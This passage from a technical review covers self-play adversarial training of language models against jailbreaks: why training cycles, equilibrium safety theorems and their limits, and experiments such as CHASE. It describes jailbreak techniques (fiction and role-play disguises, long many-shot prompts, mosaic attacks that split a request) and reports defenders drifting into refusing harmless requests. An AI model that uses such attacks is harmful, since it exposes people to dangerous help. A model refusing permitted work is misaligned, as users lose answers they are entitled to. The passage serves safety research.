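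They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with an attacker who could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. After ten rounds, classifiers trained with ordinary adversarial training labeled about 20% of the attacked images correctly, compared with about 80% for the other method. Their weights also kept changing almost three times as much per round. When the limit on pixel changes was 1.5 times as large, accuracy was 0% for ordinary adversarial training and about 50% for the other method. At twice the original limit, both scored 0%.

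One result from the digit experiments bears directly on language models. The defender in those experiments made five small updates in each round instead of retraining fully. When Balcan and colleagues cut this to one update, the two methods did about equally well. With more updates, the defender adapted more thoroughly to the latest attack, and ordinary adversarial training became less robust. Its robust accuracy was about 10 points lower with two updates than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three.

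### Small steps circle too

Smaller updates remove the abrupt flips, but the two sides can still circle the resting point. A simple example is a game in which the attacker picks a number *x*, the defender picks a number *y*, and the attacker wins *xy* from the defender. The resting point is *x* = *y* = 0.

This is less artificial than it seems. In the two-disguise game, if the attacker uses A with probability *p* and the defender blocks A with probability *q*, the attack success rate is approximately

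0.41 − 1.3 × (*p* − 0.38) × (*q* − 0.62).

This is the same product, apart from a constant, a sign and a scale factor. Here *x* and *y* measure how far each side is from its equilibrium mix.

In gradient learning, each side moves a little in the direction that would help if the other stood still. With a step size of 0.1, the attacker adds 0.1*y* to *x* and the defender subtracts 0.1*x* from *y*. If both move at once, the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

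(*x* + 0.1*y*)² + (*y* − 0.1*x*)² = 1.01 × (*x*² + *y*²).

The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at every step and doubles in about 139 steps, while the pair circles the equilibrium once every 63 steps. Halving the step size increases the doubling time to about 555 steps, but no step size makes the pair spiral inward. In the two-disguise game, the spiral would widen until one side reached a limit, such as always using A, and the contest would again resemble the original cycle of four moves.

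The attacker and defender can keep circling because each improves against the position the other is leaving. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) describes this circling as the normal result of naive gradient self-play in two-player zero-sum games.

### The average settles and the latest version does not

More careful learning rules use the whole history of play. They are usually judged by regret, which is how much better a player would have done, on average, by using the best single strategy in hindsight. A no-regret learner drives this amount to zero whatever the opponent does. If both players in a zero-sum game are no-regret learners, their average play approaches equilibrium.

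Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that the players' current play generally does not settle at an equilibrium. They studied a large family of no-regret rules in which each player chooses the mix of moves that maximizes what it would have earned so far, minus a penalty for relying on only a few moves. They modeled learning in continuous time, which corresponds to infinitely small steps. If the game has an equilibrium in which both sides use all their moves, as the two-disguise game does, then from almost any starting point play returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often. The proof uses a quantity that stays constant during learning. In the game with payoff *xy*, that quantity can be the distance from the equilibrium, so play circles the equilibrium instead of spiraling outward.

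If the equilibria use only some of the moves, the learners gradually abandon the rest and then keep shifting among those that remain. They are certain to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which each side always makes the same move. While the learners are still abandoning moves, the abandoned attacks stay defeated, which is another reason a short cross-time test can suggest escalation.

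The guarantee therefore covers a mixture of all past defenders, but a company deploys the latest one. Suppose the defender's past versions in the two-disguise game blocked A 62% of the time on average, but the latest version blocks it 85% of the time. An attacker facing the mixture succeeds about 41% of the time with either disguise, while one facing the latest version can succeed 53% of the time by using B.

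To benefit from the guarantee, the company would have to keep every past version running and pick one at random for each request. That would be expensive, and users would often get an outdated model. An attacker could also resend the same jailbreak until it reached a vulnerable version. The company could not rely on averaging the old networks' weights into a single model instead, because the averaged network need not behave like a random choice among the originals.

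### When no fixed classifier is a resting point

Balcan and colleagues' game has a resting point that training fails to reach. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a game that has no resting point unless a player randomizes. The defender can use any continuous scoring function, not only a linear one, and loses the same amount for every wrong label, however narrow the error. The attacker can move each input a limited distance.

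If the attacker faces no penalty for changing inputs, the game can have a trivial equilibrium. The attacker pushes every input toward the boundary between the two labels, whether or not the label flips, and the defender can't improve by moving the boundary. Pinot and colleagues proved that no equilibrium in deterministic strategies exists once the attacker faces a small penalty, either for the share of inputs changed or for the average distance moved. With either penalty, the attacker changes only the inputs close enough to the boundary for the label to flip. The defender's best response is to relabel the affected zone, and the old attack is then no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defense.

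In the spam models, an attacker's costs can create a resting point by making attacks unprofitable, but the penalty here is too small to deter a successful attack and stops only pointless ones. This is also the main difference from Balcan and colleagues' model, where the attacker, like the one in standard adversarial training, shifts features even when this changes no prediction. Their equilibrium depends on such shifts, because the defender ignores the example feature only while the attacker keeps shifting it by 0.3, which gains the attacker nothing. With any penalty for the shift, the attacker would stop, the mean would return to 0.3, and the defender would start using the feature again. People who write jailbreaks for a purpose are unlikely to keep up an attack that has stopped working, so Pinot and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic.

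Their remedy is to choose between classifiers at random. They proved that for any deterministic classifier, mixing it with the classifier that responds best to the optimal attack on it can give a lower loss against the worst attack. In their small example, the attacker can flip eight points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, leaving seven. Choosing between the old classifier and a new one with equal probability leaves two of the original attacks always working, makes the other six work half the time, and adds three new ones that also work half the time, for an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 successful attacks.

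On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a mixture of two networks labeled 55% of images correctly under a strong attack designed for the mixture, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 83% to 80%. The theorem establishes only an improvement over the original classifier, and Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) showed that approximate equilibria always exist. A randomizing defender can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best possible guarantee, although that guarantee applies to a single attempt.

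### Looking one step ahead

Other remedies keep a single current strategy and change how it learns. In the extragradient method, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, both sides first work out where an ordinary step would take them. They then return to where they were and take the real step with the gradient from the predicted position. In the game with payoff *xy* and a step size of 0.1, this gives

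new *x* = 0.99*x* + 0.1*y* and new *y* = 0.99*y* − 0.1*x*.

Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. With the same step size as before, the distance now halves about every 139 steps instead of doubling in that time. According to *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019), Korpelevich proved convergence at an exponential rate for games of this type.

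Optimistic gradient methods avoid the trial step by extrapolating from past gradients. They use twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which assumes that the latest change will repeat. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (de Montbrun and Renault, 2022) proved that this method also converges exponentially fast for any payoff matrix, provided the step size is in the right range and the players' numbers have no upper or lower limits.

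These guarantees are stronger than those for no-regret learning because they cover the latest strategy. The more recent *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) extends this to many older methods. For a large family of games, including two-player zero-sum games, it shows how to turn any learning process whose average strategy settles down into a new process that plays that average as its current strategy.

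Most of the convergence proofs assume that both sides know the exact gradient, but an attack generator sees only whether particular attempts worked. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) explains that players who learn from sampled payoffs must also deal with estimation errors and keep trying moves that look inferior. Learning can also fail to converge when the game itself changes. In experiments with shifting payoffs in *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (2023), extragradient converged at a step size of 0.015 while the optimistic method diverged. Developers change the game whenever they give a language model a new ability or tool, because attackers can then target it.

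Another way to stop the cycling is to penalize each player for moving away from a reference strategy. Savcı explains that with a fixed reference, play settles at the equilibrium of the penalized game, not that of the original game. Some methods therefore periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the player. Savcı's own method uses the running average of past strategies. It provably converges when play starts near equilibrium, but convergence from any starting point is only conjectured, and only for weak penalties. The method helped only where ordinary self-play cycled.

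Developers of language models already use such penalties, mainly to keep a model from losing its general abilities during further training. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a badly chosen reference can weaken security. An earlier defense against prompt injection penalized the model for answering attacked inputs differently from the undefended model, which followed the injected instructions. *SecPO* instead took its reference answers from the undefended model after removing the attack from the same inputs. This cut attack success rates by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with the earlier penalty.

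### Training against the whole history

A defender can also train against everything the attacker has done so far. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each side chooses the best move against all of the opponent's past moves, weighted equally. In the two-disguise game, the attacker uses A whenever the defender has blocked A less than 62% of the time so far, and the defender blocks A whenever the attacker has used A more than 38% of the time. Also in 1951, Julia Robinson proved that the overall frequencies of the two sides' moves converge to an equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves.

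The players' current moves may never settle. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) describes a run of rock-paper-scissors in which both players repeat one move many times before switching to the next. In the *q*th cycle, the three moves last 3*q* + 5, 3*q* + 6 and 3*q* + 7 rounds, so each cycle is longer than the one before, but the cycling never ends.

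Even the average can take a very long time to approach a resting point. The remaining gap is usually measured as the total the two sides could gain if each made its best response to the other's average play. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*t* after *t* rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) refuted the conjecture even when no ties between best responses arise. Abernethy and colleagues then showed that no fixed negative power of *t*, however slow, is a guaranteed rate for all games. For every whole number *k* from 2 upward, they constructed a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gap shrinks only as fast as *t* to the power −1/*k*. Reducing the gap tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds in the game with four moves per player, 10,000 times as many with 20 moves, and 100 million times as many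 with 76.

Double oracle is meant to save rounds by solving a small game exactly. Each side keeps a list of the moves it has found so far. The procedure finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists, and each side then adds its best response to the other side's equilibrium strategy. The procedure stops when neither side can find an improvement, and the result is an equilibrium of the full game. If the lists start with only "use A" and "block A", the attacker first adds "use B", the defender then adds "block B", and the next solution is the equilibrium with 38% and 62%.

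Double oracle always finishes because a game with finitely many moves eventually runs out of new ones to add. But *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game, at least when the choices made along the way are unlucky. The number of possible prompts is already enormous. Versions for neural networks replace exact best responses with trained ones and also produce a mixture of strategies. Training an attacker against many defenders at once, as Wallace and colleagues do, gives the attacker some of the same variety without solving for an equilibrium.

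The easiest remedy is replay, which keeps old attacks in the training data. The table shows its effect for the feature with a mean of 0.3 when the defender trains each time on all the attacks so far, with equal weight.

| Round | Attacker's shift | Mean over all attacks so far | Retrained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.20 | Negative |
| 2 | +0.5 | 0.30 | Positive |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.13 | Positive |
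| 4 | −0.5 | 0.05 | Positive |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.00 | Zero |

After five rounds, the data contain four downward shifts and one upward shift, which average −0.3, the same as the shift at the resting point. Each later attack moves the average less, so the weight stays close to zero. The latest classifier settles too, because the penalty on large weights makes the defender respond gradually. But in the two-disguise game, where the defender must block one disguise or the other, replay with exact best responses is fictitious play, and the latest defender keeps switching.

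In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested replay on programs written by a language model. The programs fought in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, the language model evolved a new program to beat earlier winners. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles in which one program beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. Training against all previous winners, up to ten, produced 77% fewer cycles than training against only the last one.

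That is a large reduction, but cycles remained. The programs also got better against unseen human-written opponents, whatever the length of the history. Their behavior changed less from round to round as well, though Kumar and colleagues estimate that settling completely would take an exponential number of rounds. Part of the slowdown is automatic, since each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a growing collection. This is a drawback for a defender, because if every round contributes equally, an entirely new jailbreak in round 100 makes up only 1% of the attacks the defender trains on.

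*Active Attacks* (2025) uses replay for language models, retraining the target at the end on attacks collected in all rounds. No theorem guarantees this will settle, and replay offers no protection against attacks nobody has found.

### Which conditions fail for large networks

Xu, Li and colleagues note in *AT-Field* that Balcan and colleagues' analysis assumes independent features, while the features inside a deep network depend on each other. A deep network also has no simple formula for its worst attack that the defender could put into the training objective, so the attacker has to search for it. According to Chen and colleagues, adversarial training takes a great deal of computation for language models, because each step requires a new attack on the latest version and finding effective text is much harder than finding small changes to an image. In their own training, they use the best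 of 240 candidates in place of the true best attack. Fictitious play and double oracle both rely on true best responses, and a double oracle that misses the strongest attack can stop too early and appear to have settled.

The contest may not be zero-sum either. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this problem arises even for image classifiers. Training can't minimize the number of errors directly, so it minimizes a smoother substitute, and they proved that the usual substitute gives no guarantee about the trained classifier's robustness. Language models add a second mismatch. In *MAGIC* (2026), which freezes the attacker while the defender trains and then reverses the roles, half of the requests in the training data are harmless. The defender benefits from answering those well, and the attacker loses nothing when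 it does. Outside zero-sum games, no-regret learning guarantees only a much weaker kind of balance. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result that such a balance can consist entirely of moves that are always worse than some alternative.

Large networks don't necessarily cycle when these conditions fail. The theorems about cycling also rest on strong assumptions, and Balcan and colleagues' experiment with single updates shows that incomplete responses can be less harmful than perfect ones. Large networks may also cycle for reasons that the two-player models leave out. Xu and colleagues argue that the training examples themselves can make a network oscillate. A network trains on small batches of examples in sequence. If two examples have similar representations in the network but different labels, and they are in different batches, each update can partly undo the other. Adversarial training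 makes such pairs more common because an attack makes an input resemble something else.

Xu and colleagues therefore matched each attacked image with the most similar unmodified one and trained on both in the same step. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy on unmodified images from 82.3% to 83.1% and accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 48.3% to 48.6%. The gains are small, so either these conflicts barely reduce accuracy or the matching misses most of them. A language model could face the same conflict if one batch taught it to refuse a harmful request disguised as fiction and the next taught it to help with a harmless story.

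## What a resting point would guarantee for a model that can refuse

At the resting point of the two-disguise game, 41% of attacks succeeded, because the defender could block only one disguise at a time. Unlike that defender, a language model can refuse any request, however the attacker words it. If refusing never counts as a failure, attacks can't keep succeeding at a resting point, since the defender would do better to refuse. Several groups that train attacker and defender together have turned this idea into a safety guarantee.

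### The theorem and its "if"

Later papers build on or criticize the version in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In its zero-sum game, the attacker writes a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model (a program that grades replies) scores the pair between −1 and 1. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe reply scores at least 0. A plain refusal scores exactly 0 because it is safe but unhelpful.

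If the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. To prove this, suppose they are at an equilibrium but the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average score to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so its current strategy must already hold the defender to −1. But the defender could raise its score to 0 against the same attacker by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

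The proof assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, that a refusal never scores below 0, and that both sides are at equilibrium. It gives no reason to think that self-play reaches equilibrium, and the cycling described in the previous section can happen in this game too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

The same reasoning applies when the two sides are only close to a resting point. Suppose neither side could gain more than 0.05 by switching strategies. Refusing everything would score 0, so the defender's average must be at least −0.05. No single prompt can then average below −0.10, or the attacker would gain more than 0.05 by sending it every time. For a request where no reply scores above 0, that allows at most one unsafe reply in ten. However, the 0.05 limit has to hold against the best possible attacker, and a developer can measure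 only the attackers it has.

### A useless defender can be at rest too

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) accept the theorem but show that a defender can satisfy it by refusing everything. An invented game with one harmful and one harmless request shows why. The entries are the defender's scores, and a helpful answer to the harmless request is worth 0.8.

| | Defender refuses everything | Defender answers everything | Defender refuses only the harmful request |
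|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker sends the harmful request** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Attacker sends the harmless request** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the defender refuses everything, it scores 0 whatever the attacker sends, so the attacker can't do better than sending only the harmful request. Against that attacker, the defender can't score above 0, so it can't do better than refusing everything. Neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

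A defender that refuses only the harmful request is also at an equilibrium. The attacker would lose 0.8 by sending the harmless request, so it sends the harmful one. The defender again scores 0 and can't improve on that. La Malfa and colleagues call this ideal defender an oracle.

All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same average score, so a developer can't tell from the score which of these two defenders training has produced. The oracle's helpfulness doesn't affect the score, because the attacker never asks a harmless question at equilibrium. In the general game, La Malfa and colleagues' argument requires an attacker that concentrates on prompts for which no reply is worth more than a refusal.

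Liu and colleagues had anticipated the problem. In their training, the attacker rewrites requests from a fixed collection, half of them harmless, instead of choosing its topics freely. It also earns reward when the defender refuses a harmless request. This changes the result, though La Malfa and colleagues treat it as a detail that doesn't and leave it out of their model. *MAGIC* uses a similar reward with published values, so the effect is easy to calculate. The defender gets 1 for a safe reply and −1 for an unsafe one, plus 0.5 if it was right to answer or refuse and −0.5 if it was wrong. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1.0, and one that refuses only the harmful requests averages 1.5. Refusing everything is therefore no longer a resting point, provided the defender can tell the two kinds of request apart.

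If the attacker disguises requests so well that the defender can't tell which are harmful, refusing everything scores 1.0 and answering everything scores 0, so refusing everything is again the better choice. Training does seem to push models toward refusal. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, where the model did not reason privately before each reply, the trained model complied with only 53% of harmless requests written to look harmful, down from 98%.

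### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues use a single model for both roles and tell it in its instructions which one to play. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the contest. For a prompt and reply that score *r*, the combined training update is

*r* × (change that makes the reply more likely − change that makes the prompt more likely).

When the defender resists and *r* is positive, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. When a jailbreak works and *r* is negative, the update makes the attack more likely and the unsafe reply less likely. If the attacker and defender were separate models, each would receive one of these changes. In a shared model, both changes fall on the same weights, so learning to refuse a request can also alter what the model writes when it plays the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues expect such a model to stall in a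 middle ground they call self-consistency, where its attacks no longer target its own weaknesses. From the outside, this would look like settling, as it would with a collapsed attack generator.

Their formal support for this is weaker than the argument itself. They calculate that a step that improves the defender changes the attacker's score by an amount that depends on how much the two gradients overlap. But in a zero-sum game any gain for the defender lowers the attacker's score, with or without shared weights. Sharing weights does damage only if the step also makes the model write worse attacks, and the equations don't show how often that happens. The experiments are better evidence. When La Malfa and colleagues froze the model and trained a small add-on for each role, the resulting attacker jailbroke the original version of their smallest model 35% of the time, compared with 18% for an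 attacker trained with shared weights.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) raise a simpler objection to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that will write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender.

### Why the two aims are not exact opposites

Paulus and colleagues also reject the zero-sum game itself. Their defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would earn the opposite of the defender's reward, so it could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. An attacker that learned this would not need to learn how to obtain harmful help, and the defender would get no practice in withholding it.

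Their method, AdvGame, therefore gives the attacker the opposite goal instead of the negative of the defender's score. On a harmful request, the defender is rewarded for deflecting and the attacker is rewarded if the defender complies. On a harmless request, the defender is rewarded for complying and the attacker is rewarded if the defender deflects. Gibberish now earns the attacker nothing, and it can win only by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The attacker and defender are separate models. The judge compares pairs of replies, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each reply alone. It sees the original request but not the attacker's rewording, so the attacker has fewer ways to manipulate it.

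Once the game is no longer zero-sum, it can have several equilibria, as the spam models could. AdvGame avoids this problem by penalizing each model for moving away from a reference model, much as Brückner and Scheffer penalized moves in their spam game. With the penalty, the defender has exactly one best distribution of replies to any prompt. The attacker then has exactly one best response to that defender, so the equilibrium is unique.

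The penalty also changes what the equilibrium guarantees. The defender's best distribution gives each reply a probability proportional to

(its probability in the reference model) × exp(reward ÷ penalty weight).

At equilibrium, the defender still has some chance of giving any reply that the reference model might give. For example, the reference model might answer a prompt safely half the time and unsafely half the time, with the penalty weight set to 0.1, as in Paulus and colleagues' experiments. If the judge prefers the safe reply in 95% of comparisons, the equilibrium defender gives the unsafe one less than once in a trillion replies. If the judge prefers the safe reply in only 55%, the equilibrium defender gives the unsafe one about 12% of the time.

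### Who moves first

A model sees the user's prompt before it replies. *MAGIC* builds this order into the game and aims for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's reply to every prompt must be the best possible one, including for prompts the attacker never sends. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires much less of the defender's replies to those unsent prompts.

The two guarantees differ when replies are random, as a language model's usually are. Suppose that for some prompt the defender gives a useful answer worth 0.5 nine times in ten and an unsafe one worth −1 otherwise. Its average score is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. Liu and colleagues' theorem can allow this, because once replies are random it guarantees only that the average is at least 0. *MAGIC*'s theorem rules it out, because a best response puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. These score at least as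 much as a refusal, so every reply the defender might give is safe. For a plainly harmful request, where nothing scores above 0, the two guarantees are the same, since even a rare unsafe reply would pull the average below 0.

Subgame perfection also rules out the useless defender in La Malfa and colleagues' argument, because refusing a harmless request isn't the best reply when an answer would score 0.8, even if the attacker never makes that request. But the stronger guarantee nearly restates its own assumption, since a defender that has found the best reply to every prompt is safe on every prompt. The hard part is finding those replies, and *MAGIC* acknowledges that computing the equilibrium exactly is intractable for language models. In practice, the defender learns only from the prompts that the current attacker writes.

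Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, make the defender the leader, the player who moves first, as Brückner and Scheffer did for spam filters. This is compatible with the user speaking first in each conversation, because a developer releases a model before anyone attacks it. The game covers a whole conversation. The attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1 for a jailbreak, and both get 0 otherwise.

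In one of their examples, a user asks for something harmful through role-play. The defender declines and offers a safer tip, but a follow-up question that builds on the tip can then get through. The defender therefore has to anticipate the attacker's later moves when choosing each reply, working backward from the end of the conversation. But these payoffs give the defender no credit for helping, so blocking everything from the start is again an optimal strategy.

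Han and Zhu can't solve the full game either, because there are unlimited possible conversations, so they define a local equilibrium around the current conversation. They use a program borrowed from robot route planning to generate nearby variations of the attack, then measure how often these succeed on average. If the current prompt works, the defender has made an error. If it fails but many variations work, the defender has been lucky. In a local equilibrium, the prompt and almost all of its variations fail.

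Unlike the global theorems, this gives developers a condition they can check. But the condition is lenient because it concerns an average, and a persistent attacker needs only one success. It also covers only the neighborhood of prompts the program has searched.

### Behavior that is only unlikely

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring back unsafe behavior that training has made very rare. Under those assumptions, such training is not a close substitute for an equilibrium.

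They treat a language model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well. Before any prompt, the bad component has weight *α*, which safety training makes very small. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Each sentence that is more typical of the bad component raises that component's weight, and the model continues the text accordingly. If each such sentence raises the logarithm of the odds by at least *β* on average, the bad component takes over after about log(1/*α*) ÷ *β* sentences. To bring the model's average behavior within *ε* of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

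(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4) ÷ *β*.

Making the bad component much rarer adds little protection, because the length of the attack grows only with the logarithm of 1/*α*. Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Meta's Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log(1/*α*) and 5 to 20 for *β*. With 20 and 5, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 500 million, yet five sentences are enough to get within 0.1 of its behavior. Making that component a thousand times rarer would add fewer than two sentences to the attack. Generating 1,000 replies and showing only the best-behaved one would add the same amount. Fixed safety instructions at the start of the conversation help more, since the extra length an attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as evidence for the good component, and the attacker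 has to outweigh them.

The theorem makes substantial assumptions. Any model can be written as a mixture of two components, but the theorem needs a bad component that stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one as the prompt grows. Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if this distinction fades slowly, but not if it vanishes. Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so they used a copy of Llama 2 trained to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad one. Text from that copy made the original model behave badly after about three sentences, close to what their formula predicted. However, they tested traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from giving detailed help with a weapon. A model might be easy to push into a rude persona and still lack a component that gives competent dangerous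 instructions to anyone who asks.

Later evidence fits the theorem's basic prediction that longer prompts help the attacker. Paulus and colleagues cite Anil and colleagues (2024), who filled prompts with 30 to 200 examples of a model misbehaving. These prompts worked against all the major language models, and more examples worked better. The theorem concerns a model with fixed weights that only a prompt can influence, so it doesn't rule out defenses such as a separate filter that withholds replies. As defenses, Wolf and colleagues suggest limiting the length of prompts or steering the model's internal activity while it writes.

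Their result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' theorem, but it makes being close to an equilibrium much less reassuring. In the earlier calculation, up to one reply in ten could be unsafe if neither side could gain more than 0.05, counting every prompt the attacker might send. If Wolf and colleagues' assumptions hold and prompts can be as long as the attacker likes, a model with any bad component left isn't near an equilibrium, because a suitable prompt would give the attacker almost the maximum payoff. A nearly safe model can be stable only if the attacker is limited, for example by a maximum prompt length.

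### Harm that the game does not score

In all these theorems, "safe" means that the reward model or judge gives a passing score. Paulus and colleagues warn that safety judges are hard to check, because there is no agreed correct answer and scores are inconsistent across contexts. If a judge scores a harmful reply as helpful, the defender is rewarded for giving it. The attacker earns nothing for provoking it, so training doesn't push the attacker to find more such replies. Self-play therefore tends to leave such errors uncorrected, and even a perfect equilibrium could include them.

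Liu and colleagues' game also scores one prompt and one reply at a time. Someone who wants help with a dangerous project can break it into questions that each look harmless. The defender can answer each one safely by the judge's standard, even though the answers together provide help it should refuse. La Malfa and colleagues call these mosaic attacks and leave them to future work. A game over whole conversations, like Han and Zhu's, could in principle penalize the combined answers, but not if the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

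Finally, the proof of Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes the attacker can send any prompt the defender handles badly, but a trained attacker can't send a prompt it would never write. Liu and colleagues reward their attacker for staying close to the request it was given, and AdvGame's penalty keeps its attacker near ordinary readable text. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that they don't aim to protect the model itself against attacks made of unreadable strings of characters, which they would leave to a separate filter that detects improbable text. In their tests, such strings succeeded 25% of the time against one of their trained defenders, compared with 7% to 11% for readable attacks.

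## Experiments that train attacker and defender together

Since 2024, several research groups have trained attack generators and defenders against each other on small open-weight models. Some of these groups prove that the defender would be safe if training settled, but they don't prove that it will settle. Most runs ended with far fewer successful attacks than they began with. It is much less clear whether they had settled, because few groups ran tests that would distinguish settling from a slow cycle or from an attacker that had stopped trying new attacks.

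### Three rounds with a shrinking harm score

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit claim of convergence. Its attacker is a language model with 14 billion parameters, instructed to reword a harmful request while keeping its aim, but given no example jailbreaks. The attacker writes eight rewordings of each of 1,000 requests. Each rewording's reward is the product of two scores, one for how specific and convincing the defender's reply is and one for how well that reply serves the original request. Because the scores are multiplied, the attacker can't get a high reward by turning a harmful request into a harmless one that the defender will answer.

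The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the eight attempts at the same request and makes the better-than-average ones more likely.

Markasserithodi and colleagues first trained the defender, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with GRPO on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewordings that had worked against it. After this stage it refused only 48% of those rewordings, so they sampled many replies from it, kept the best refusals, and trained it to imitate them, mixing in harmless questions to limit over-refusal. In the next round, the attacker resumed training against the new defender.

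They tested each defender on 200 harmful requests, using five existing jailbreak methods that neither side had trained on. A refusal scores 0. Any other reply is rated from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing, and the two ratings are rescaled to a harm score between 0 and 1.

| | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm score of the five outside methods** | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
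| **Success rate of the trained attacker** | | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| **Harm score of the trained attacker** | | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The trained attacker got past refusal more and more often, but what it obtained became vaguer and less convincing. The average score of its successes fell from about 0.92 to 0.39 and then 0.29. Its harm score is this average multiplied by its success rate, and by the third round the two trends nearly canceled out. On one of the two collections of requests, the harm score went from 0.311 in round two to 0.306 in round three.

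Markasserithodi and colleagues call the shrinking gains against the outside methods "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game". The harm score fell by 0.207, then 0.110, then 0.047, so each drop was roughly half the one before. If later drops keep shrinking at the latest rate, they will total about 0.035, and the score will level off near 0.08. If each is exactly half the one before, the score will level off near 0.07. In either case, the contest would settle with the model still giving some harmful help.

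The average also combines methods whose scores followed different trends. PAIR, one of the five methods, rewrites its prompt in response to each refusal. Its harm score went from 0.667 to 0.508, 0.346 and 0.248, so its second drop was as large as its first. Even in round three, it avoided a refusal more than half the time. Translating requests into less common languages became slightly more effective than against the original model, though its score stayed below 0.1. A floor calculated from the average is therefore little help in predicting where either method's score will end up.

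Three rounds are also too few to rule out a later cycle. In each round the defender trains on that round's new bypasses, and this kind of retraining can cycle. None of the outside methods became more successful again after round one, which is evidence against a very short cycle, but even the two-disguise game takes four moves to return to its start. A cross-time test would have needed only 12 pairings, since there are three attackers and four defenders, counting the original model. The experiment also never trained an attacker against the final defender, because the attacker moves first in each round.

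The defender became more robust, but it lost general ability and refused many harmless requests. After round one, its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation and reasoning, had fallen from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless instructions, but it complied with only 44% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to resemble harmful requests. For harmless questions set in games or stories, the figure was 8%, because the attacker had learned to use fiction and the defender had learned to refuse it. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a reasonable trade because so many real jailbreaks rely on pretending.

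They report these side effects only for round one. The defender refused more attacks in rounds two and three, but it may also have refused more harmless requests, so the later improvement could partly be a drift toward refusing everything.

### Ten rounds of rewritten instructions

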